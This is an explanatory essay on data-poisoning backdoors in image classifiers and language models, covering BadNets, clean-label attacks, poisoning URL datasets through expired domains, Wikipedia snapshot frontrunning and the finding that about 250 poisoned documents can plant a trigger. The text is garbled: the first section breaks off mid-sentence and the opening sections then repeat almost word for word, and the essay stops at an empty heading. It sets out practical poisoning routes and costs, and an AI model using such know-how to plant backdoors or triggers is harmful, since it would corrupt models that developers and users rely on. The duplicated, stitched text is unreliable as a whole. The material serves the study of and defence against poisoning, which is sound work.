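# Data-poisoning backdoors from public data, third-party datasets and outsourced training: threat models and the limits of exact-trigger tests

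## What a poisoned dataset does to a model

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns from tampered training data. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a trigger, which may be a pattern, a phrase or some other property, it gives an output that an attacker chose. Researchers call the tampering data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known case to 2006, when an attack corrupted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Its taxonomy of attacks credits *BadNets*, a 2017 paper on road signs, with the first backdoor attack. The paper's example of a stop sign with a sticker on it is still the standard one in the field.

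To see how a backdoor gets into a model, start with an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Nobody writes rules for recognising a stop sign. A developer collects pictures x, each with a label y for the right class, and chooses a neural network f, which is a long formula with very many adjustable numbers in it, the weights θ. For each picture the network computes a probability for every class, and the most probable class is its answer. A loss function L measures how far that answer lies from the label. Training adjusts the weights, a small batch of pictures at a time, so as to lower the average loss over all n examples:

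θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The network can learn any regularity that lowers the loss, whether it is a red octagon or an accident of how someone collected the pictures, because nothing in this formula refers to stop signs. After training, the developer measures accuracy on pictures held back from training and deploys the network if accuracy is high enough. This test doesn't detect a backdoor because the held-back pictures don't contain the trigger.

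### The stop sign with a yellow square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the training pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and relabelled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs. Then they trained a standard sign detector on the originals and the altered copies together.

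The poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned one. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as a trigger (94.2% and 93.7%). The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how often it would.

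Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the bomb backdoor. The average obscured this drop because accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. A user who checked each class separately would have had reason to suspect a problem.

In general terms, the attacker picks a target class t, the label that triggered inputs should receive, and a function T that adds the trigger to a picture. For each selected training pair, the poisoning step is

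(x, y) → (T(x), t)

Here x is a picture of a stop sign, y is "stop", T pastes on the yellow square and t is "speed limit". The attacker may replace the original pair with the altered copy or, as Gu and colleagues did, keep the original and add the altered copy. The rest of the dataset stays the same, and training uses the same formula as before.

An attacker can plant a basic backdoor by altering the training data, without access to the network. Gu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who runs the whole training and may change its settings or even set weights by hand. In some of their experiments with handwritten digits, they had to adjust the settings before training converged. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the basic attack without this extra control on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With an ordinary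 network and training procedure, 75 altered images out of 50,000 were enough to plant the backdoor.

### Why training picks up the trigger

The 75 poisoned images don't, in a sense, have to outweigh the other 49,925 to change what the network learns. Partway through training, the octagon predicts "stop" correctly nearly everywhere but fails on the few pictures with a yellow square, so the loss on those pictures is high. As Turner and colleagues point out, the usual training method gives more weight to examples on which the network does badly, so these few pictures have a large influence. Training could lower their loss by memorising each one separately, but it is easier to make a single adjustment so that the yellow square counts heavily towards "speed limit". This works for all the poisoned pictures because the square looks much the same in each and always goes with the same label, and it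 barely raises the loss on ordinary signs because they have no yellow squares.

Researchers call a cue of this kind a shortcut. It is easy to learn and predictive in the training data, but irrelevant to the real task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as a spurious correlation that the attacker creates by distorting the sample. The link between yellow squares and speed limits, for example, exists in the dataset but not on real roads. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the network as learning two tasks at once, the main one and the attacker's, and using the same set of labels for both. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn both tasks, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues state explicitly in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022).

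If the trigger is easier to learn, the network should learn it early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked nine attacks through training and found that the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few passes over the data. It fell even faster for the stronger attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a later and broader study, reports the same pattern in most cases, but in some runs of the BadNets attack the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss. The backdoor still worked well in those runs, so a backdoor does not have to be learned quickly to be effective.

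*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, which added a second branch to a normal CIFAR-10 network. This branch is only two layers deep and runs straight from the picture to the final classification. Early in training, it responded to the trigger more often than the deep branch did, but classified ordinary pictures less accurately. This suggests that, at least in this setup, a network needs fewer layers to learn a trigger than to classify ordinary pictures well.

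A network learns a planted rule the same way it learns everything else, so a backdoor can form without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines "natural backdoors" in models that process program code, where certain tokens happen to occur with one label in clean but biased data and the model learns to rely on them. NIST cites a related theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

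The poisoned examples specify how the network should respond to this yellow square. Its response to an orange square, or to a larger one further up the sign, depends on how it generalised from those examples, and a test that reuses the original square cannot show what that response will be.

### Feature space

A network processes a picture in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and in the later layers these lists reflect the picture's content more than its individual pixels. One can read such a list as the coordinates of a point in a feature space, where pictures that the network treats alike tend to lie close together. The last layer divides this space into regions, one per class.

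Putting a sticky note on a stop sign moves the image only slightly in a clean network's feature space, but in a backdoored network with the note as its trigger, it moves the image into the target class's region. In the last convolutional layer of a poisoned sign network (the last of the layers that scan for visual patterns), Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that in effect detected the trigger. These neurons became active only when the trigger was present, while the others hardly reacted to it. The group's digit classifier already had such a detector in its first layer, but the sign network did not. The researchers suspect this is because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build the detector over several layers.

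Whether poisoned images form a tight cluster in feature space depends on which part of the network is examined. In the two-branch experiment from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, most of them clustered in the shallow branch, but in the deep branch they were scattered, often near their true classes. A defender who searches for a cluster may therefore miss them if they look only at deep features.

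### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

Three numbers describe most backdoor experiments. The following example is invented for illustration.

A training set holds 50,000 images in ten classes. An attacker adds a trigger to 500 of them and gives those 500 the target label. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added, is 500 / 50,000 = 1%.

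The developer has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. An unpoisoned network gets 9,400 right (94%) and the poisoned one gets 9,300 (93%).

For the attack success rate, or ASR, a researcher sets aside the 1,000 test images that truly belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. The poisoned network assigns 8,910 of them to the target class, so the ASR is 8,910 / 9,000 = 99%. Turner and colleagues write the definition as a conditional probability:

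ASR = Pr[ f_θ(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. A network without a backdoor assigns most of those images to that class anyway, so counting them would give a failed attack a score of nearly 10%. Even with the condition, such a network rarely scores exactly zero, because it misclassifies some other images as the target class. A low ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the ASR of a backdoor-free network for comparison.

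In the example, the one-percentage-point drop in clean accuracy amounts to 100 extra mistakes. This drop would suggest a problem only to someone who had also trained a model on an unpoisoned version of the same data. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, the user has no such model for comparison and accepts any network whose accuracy on private test data clears a threshold.

Papers measure poisoning rates and attack success differently. Turner and colleagues often give the poisoning rate within the target class, so their "6%" is 300 images, or 0.6% of the whole training set. The 90.3% for the yellow square covers only stop signs. With language models, there may be no target class. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when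 a particular short phrase precedes the question. ASR is then the share of triggered prompts on which the model follows the wrong suggestion. A working backdoor brings it to nearly 100%, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker pairs altered inputs with labels that do not fit them, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the picture will notice the error. To test how easily such poison can be detected, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to score a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. Among the 300 images whose labels the classifier scored as least plausible, about 20 were poisoned. That is only a fifth of the poisoned images, but even one obviously mislabelled image might be enough to make someone suspicious.

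*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, defines clean-label poisoning as poisoning in which the altered inputs keep their semantically correct labels. In the road-sign example, the attacker would put yellow squares on genuine speed-limit signs and leave the stop signs alone.

Done naively, this mostly fails. Turner and colleagues added a trigger to correctly labelled images and found that even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class out of ten. The reason follows from the shortcut account. The network can already classify those images by their ordinary content, the loss on them is low, and so there is little pressure to use the trigger. I think of the result as the best support for that account, except that

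## What a poisoned dataset does to a model

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns from tampered training data. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input has a trigger, which may be a pattern, a phrase or some other property, the model gives an output the attacker chose. Researchers call this tampering "data poisoning". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known case to 2006, when an attack corrupted software that generated signatures for computer worms. It traces the first backdoor attack of this kind to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), whose stop sign with a sticker on it became the field's standard example.

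To see how a backdoor gets into a model, start with an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Nobody writes rules for recognising a stop sign. A developer collects pictures x, each with a label y for the right class, and chooses a neural network f, which is a long formula with very many adjustable numbers in it, the weights θ. For each picture the network computes a probability for every class, and the most probable class is its answer. A loss function L measures how far that answer lies from the label. Training adjusts the weights, a small batch of pictures at a time, so as to lower the average loss over all n examples:

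θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Because nothing in this formula refers to stop signs, the network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, whether it is a red octagon or an accident of how someone collected the pictures. The developer then measures accuracy on pictures not used in training and deploys the network if accuracy is high enough. This test misses a backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

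### The stop sign with a yellow square

Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each one, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Then they trained a standard sign detector on the original pictures and the altered copies together.

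On ordinary pictures, the poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data. With the yellow square added, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as a trigger (94.2% and 93.7%). The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the attack can work on a physical sign, but not how often it would.

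Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb, but a small rise in accuracy on warning signs masked the drop in the average. A user who checked accuracy for each class would have had reason to question the model.

In general terms, the attacker picks a target class t, the label that triggered inputs should receive, and a function T that adds the trigger to a picture. For each selected training pair, the poisoning step is

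(x, y) → (T(x), t)

Here x is a picture of a stop sign, y is "stop", T adds the yellow square to the picture, and t is "speed limit". The attacker may replace the original pair with the altered copy or keep both. The rest of the dataset and the training formula stay the same.

An attacker can carry out the basic attack by altering training data, without access to the network. Gu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who runs the whole training and may change its settings or set weights by hand. In some of their experiments with handwritten digits, they had to adjust the settings before training converged. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the basic attack with an ordinary network and training procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that altering 75 of the 50,000 images was enough.

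### Why training picks up the trigger

In a sense, the 75 poisoned images don't have to outweigh the other 49,925 to implant a backdoor. Partway through training, the sign network has learned to predict "stop" from the octagon. This is correct for nearly every picture but wrong for the few with a yellow square, so the loss on those is high. Turner and colleagues point out that the usual training method gives more weight to examples on which the network does badly, so these few pictures have a large influence for their number. Training could lower their loss by memorising each one separately, but it is simpler to make the yellow square count heavily towards "speed limit". The square looks much the same in every poisoned picture and always goes with the same label, so this one adjustment works for all of them. It has almost no effect on the other pictures, because ordinary signs carry no yellow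 squares.

Researchers call a cue of this kind a shortcut because it is easy to learn and predictive in the training data but irrelevant to the real task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a trigger as a spurious correlation that the attacker creates by distorting the sample. Yellow squares are linked to speed limits in the dataset, but not on real roads. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the network as learning two tasks at once, the main one and the attacker's, with the same set of labels for both. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn both tasks, as *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly.

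If the trigger is easier to learn than the normal task, the network should learn it early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked training under nine attacks and found that, in the first few passes over the data, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and faster still for stronger attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports the same pattern in most cases, but under the BadNets attack the poisoned loss sometimes fell more slowly than the clean loss, and the backdoor still worked well in the end. Fast learning is therefore a common sign of a backdoor, but defenders cannot rely on it.

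*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a more direct experiment. It adds a second, two-layer branch to a normal CIFAR-10 network, connecting the image directly to the final classification. Early in training, this shallow branch responded to the trigger more often than the deep branch did, but it was worse at classifying ordinary images. Two layers are evidently enough to respond to the trigger, at least in this one small network.

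Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines "natural backdoors" in models that process program code. These form when certain tokens happen to correlate with one label in clean but biased data and the model learns to rely on them. NIST cites a related theoretical result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

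The poisoned examples specify only how the network should respond to this yellow square. Its response to an orange square, or to a larger one further up the sign, depends on how it happened to generalise from those examples, and a test that reuses the original square cannot reveal that response.

### Feature space

A network processes a picture in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and in the later layers these lists reflect the picture's content more than its individual pixels. Such a list gives the coordinates of a point in the feature space, where pictures that the network treats alike tend to lie close together. The last layer divides this space into regions, one per class.

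In a clean network, adding a sticky note to a stop sign usually moves the image only a short way through feature space. In a backdoored network, the trigger moves it into the target class's region. In the last convolutional layer of a poisoned sign network (convolutional layers scan for visual patterns), Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger left the other neurons unaffected, so some of the coordinates of feature space had in effect become a trigger detector. Their digit classifier already had such a detector in its first layer, but the sign network did not. They suspect this is partly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build the detector over several layers.

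Whether poisoned images cluster in feature space depends on where in the network one looks, so a defender cannot always find them by searching for a cluster. In the two-branch experiment, most of them clustered in the shallow branch, but in the deep branch they were scattered, often near their true classes.

### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and clean accuracy

Three numbers describe most backdoor experiments. The example that follows uses invented figures, purely for illustration.

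A training set holds 50,000 images in ten classes. An attacker adds a trigger to 500 of them and gives those 500 the target label. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added, is 500 / 50,000 = 1%.

The developer has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. An unpoisoned network gets 9,400 right (94%) and the poisoned one 9,300 (93%).

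For the attack success rate, or ASR, a researcher sets aside the 1,000 test images that truly belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. The poisoned network assigns 8,910 of them to the target class, so the ASR is 8,910 / 9,000 = 99%. Turner and colleagues write the definition as a conditional probability:

ASR = Pr[ f_θ(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. A network without a backdoor classifies most of those images as the target class anyway, so counting them would give a completely failed attack a score of nearly 10%. Even with the condition, such a network rarely scores exactly zero, because it misclassifies some other images as the target class. A low ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the ASR of a network without a backdoor for comparison.

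The one-point drop in clean accuracy in the example amounts to 100 extra mistakes. This could be a clue only to someone who has trained the same model on clean data for comparison. The user Gu and colleagues describe has no such model and accepts any network whose accuracy on private test data meets a threshold.

Papers define their measures differently. Turner and colleagues often give the poisoning rate within the target class, so their "6%" is 300 images, or 0.6% of the whole training set. The 90.3% for the yellow square covers stop signs only. With language models there may be no target class. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When a particular short phrase precedes the question, the model agrees with the user instead. ASR is then the share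 of triggered prompts on which the model follows the wrong suggestion. A working backdoor raises ASR to nearly 100%, and a stealthy one leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker pairs altered inputs with labels that do not fit them, such as a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the picture will notice the error. Turner and colleagues tested how easily such poison can be detected. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to score a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. The 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least plausible included about 20 of the poisoned ones. That is only about a fifth of the poison, but a few obvious mislabels may be enough to make someone suspicious.

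*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, defines clean-label poisoning as poisoning in which the altered inputs keep their semantically correct labels. With road signs, the attacker would put yellow squares on genuine speed-limit signs and leave the stop signs unchanged.

Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images mostly fails on its own. When Turner and colleagues tried it, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class out of ten, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. The network can already classify those images by their ordinary content, so the loss on them is low and training does little to make the network rely on the trigger. The researchers then altered the images slightly to make them harder for a network to classify, while a person would still agree with the label. Seventy-five such images gave an ASR above 50% for half the classes. Throughout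 training, the loss on the poisoned images was high when the trigger was removed, which means that the network was relying on the trigger to classify them correctly. When every training image of the target class was poisoned, the network misclassified that entire class whenever the trigger was absent.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that change labels, and still reach a lower ASR. NIST agrees that they typically need more poisoned samples. It still considers the setting more realistic, mainly because attackers may not control the labels rather than because humans might inspect the data. For instance, an attacker can upload files to a malware-sharing service, but antivirus software labels them.

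### Neighbouring attacks

Stickers on stop signs have also been used to create adversarial examples, which are inputs modified so that an existing model gets them wrong. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got an unpoisoned classifier to misread it in 100% of images from lab tests and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The attacker had no influence on training, and had to study the finished model to compute a sticker pattern that exploited its weaknesses. Someone planting a backdoor can choose any sticker, because the model learns to respond to it during training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two attacks by timing, since a backdoor attack acts both in training and at test time, while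 an adversarial example acts only once the model is in use.

Showing the same sticker to a network trained on clean data can show whether errors come from the backdoor or from the sticker itself. Gu and colleagues did this with the yellow square, in a variant of their attack that makes the backdoored network assign signs to a random wrong class. The clean network's average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the square covers part of the sign or is unfamiliar. The backdoored network's accuracy dropped to 1.3%.

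Some other poisoning attacks only aim to make a model less accurate overall. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, an attacker swaps the labels of dogs and parrots in part of a dataset, and the resulting classifier makes more mistakes on every kind of test picture. This attack involves no trigger, and the developer can usually spot the damage in the ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it makes the model misclassify only one particular dog, or a handful of particular inputs. A backdoor also preserves ordinary accuracy, but it can affect far more inputs because the attacker can add the trigger to any input later.

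A data-poisoning backdoor changes the values of a network's weights, but not their number or the network's architecture. It adds no code and can only make the network produce the wrong output. The word "backdoor" can also suggest malicious software, which a model file may contain. NIST lists models and components from suppliers that carry malicious code among supply-chain attacks. Such code runs on the computer that loads it and can, for example, copy or delete files. A malware scanner looks for this code and does not examine the weights for a backdoor, so a clean scan does not rule one out.

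## Poisoning through public data

An outsider can poison a training set without breaking into the developer's computers, because developers collect much of their data from places where outsiders can write. This kind of attacker, called a poison-only attacker, can alter some training examples but not the model, the training code or the schedule, and can't be sure which pages the developer will collect. Most early work on poisoning assumed that the bad examples were already in the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get them there.

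### Lapsed websites and frozen edits

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from handing out copies of the pictures. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million captioned pictures. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the pictures themselves. Years can pass between the list's compilation and a download, and in the meantime some of the websites' domain registrations lapse. Whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve any picture at the listed address, while the old caption stays in the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

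Some image datasets are distributed as lists of URLs, so an attacker can poison them by buying expired domains on the list and serving different images. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets had more expired domains, and $1,000 bought control of at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 collection of celebrity faces. New datasets could be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, researchers bought six expired domains from each one, returned only error messages and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

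The attacker can't write the captions, so they have to look for pictures whose existing captions suit their purpose. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this is enough by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and training a model on it. Their attempts to make the model misclassify a particular picture succeeded 60% of the time, and their attempts to get a particular picture flagged as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. The experiment shows that an outsider's pictures can change what a model does, but it didn't test a backdoor, because neither attack used a trigger.

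The other route, which the researchers call frontrunning, is to edit a Wikipedia article shortly before it is copied into a snapshot. Developers train on these periodic snapshots, which keep whatever was on the page at the moment of copying. Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a reversion made after the copy doesn't change the snapshot. In 2022 an outsider could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour. From 18 months of edits and reversions, the researchers estimated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could have made it into a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected account bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

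The maintainers of six of the image datasets, including LAION-400M, have responded to the warning by publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check these hashes to the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Anyone who uses it is safe from split-view poisoning but loses data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. The rest of those online had changed, probably mostly because websites resize and re-encode their images, and a strict check discards them all. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

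The researchers suggested that Wikipedia's snapshots copy articles in random order, or that each snapshot be held back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' reversions from that time. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

Neither defence helps much with general web crawls, which supply most of the training text for language models. A crawl has no trusted original to compare against and no editor who reviews every page. How much this matters depends on how many poisoned pages an attacker needs.

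### Two hundred and fifty documents

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text called the corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant several kinds of unwanted behaviour, and that 0.001% is enough for the simplest kind. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, even 0.1% is a billion poisoned tokens.

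Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data is the right thing to measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

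A poisoned document began with a stretch of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker's rule was to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which for a text of m tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) · Σ log p(token_j | the tokens before it) )

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because much of it is predictable, while random tokens have very high perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 unfamiliar passages, with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

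The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this made no visible difference. The models also learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents, which was especially clear in the runs with 500.

Souly and colleagues also planted a subtler behaviour than gibberish, a switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through its original training, and mixed poison into the data. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples predicted the ASR, while the rate had little effect. The exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each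 batch contained more of them. They suspect that the ASR depends on the number of weight updates that include some poison, and a batch with more poison uses more examples on a single update.

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs is "near-constant" in the sense that it stays roughly the same as the clean data grows. It still depends on how the poison is spread across training batches and probably on the behaviour being taught, so 250 does not hold for every backdoor. In one experiment, the researchers trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison, and the model needed about four batches of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,000 in all, to learn the language switch. Packing the poison this densely is inefficient, so 4,000 is not the minimum for that behaviour.

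The same held for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a much smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and found that ASR still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The curve that they fitted to these runs is

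ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples in it. If one solves this for β, a hundredfold increase in n raises the number needed for any given ASR by only three or four. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact form deserves little weight.

The researchers repeated the German switch on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Raising the attack success rate above 80% took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than dataset size. In the smallest dataset, lowering it increased the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Members of the public rarely write fine-tuning data, so a contractor or vendor is a more likely attacker at that stage.

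### Why a count differs from a share

The poisoned documents in the pretraining runs averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares an attack that uses this fixed number of documents with one that needs 0.1% of the corpus. The last row is an extrapolation to a size that Souly and colleagues did not test.

| Corpus | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents needed for 0.1% |
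|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

A growing corpus protects the developer if an attack requires a fixed share of the training data. An attacker who could write 7,000 documents to poison the small model would have to write 22 times as many for the 13-billion-parameter one, and most people would be unable to write enough for a corpus of ten trillion tokens. If the attack instead requires a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus gives no such protection. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects from more websites gives outsiders more places to add poisoned documents.

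Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to make a model unlearn the backdoor. This helps explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly fixed as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

Other kinds of damage do follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on corpora with a known fraction ε of corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

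Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

The constant C and the exponent a varied with model size and length of training, but the damage grew with the poisoned fraction in every case. The researchers measured general quality, without a trigger, and used far more poison than a backdoor needs. Their finding is compatible with the 250-document result and helps explain why ordinary quality checks miss a backdoor, since a few hundred documents in a corpus of billions of tokens should leave average perplexity almost unchanged.

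The evidence for a fixed count of poisoned documents still comes largely from one group and stops at models of 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest current models are much bigger. It adds that the planted behaviour was producing gibberish, and that nobody has shown 250 documents to be enough for a complicated behaviour, such as a standing policy of leaking a user's data. Souly and colleagues had already left open whether harder behaviours need more poison.

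### Getting past the filters

Sceptics also object that Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the corpus, whereas a real attacker has to post them online and can't be sure they will reach it. The crawler may never visit the page, the software that extracts plain text may drop the passage, and developers then remove duplicates and discard most of what is left as low quality. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus might therefore have to post many more, whatever the model's size.

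Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to put a figure on this for comment sections. They worked with saved copies of real web pages, swapped existing comments for their own text, and ran the pages through the public software that prepares Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The chance that an attempt succeeds is a product of three probabilities:

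P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted text, and the filters then kept 5.5% of the pages. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

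Filtering makes the attack take several hundred times more work but doesn't rule it out. The estimate probably somewhat overstates what an attacker could do. It assumes an attacker can post on every page with comments, although many sites block automated posting, and it is based on one filtering pipeline, while large companies use their own. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, so nobody has tested the estimate in practice.

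The two halves of the calculation also rest on different kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues planted short, natural-looking questions and answers of about 38 words. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues were much longer and ended in hundreds of random tokens, so a quality filter has a better chance of catching them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but let through about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The best evidence that a small number of poisoned documents is enough therefore comes from a kind of poison that is relatively easy to remove.

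Whether poisoned text reaches the corpus depends partly on how the attacker places it. Advertisements also put an outsider's words on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that ads don't reach the corpus, because browsers load them separately and the text a crawler saves doesn't include them.

### What later training removes

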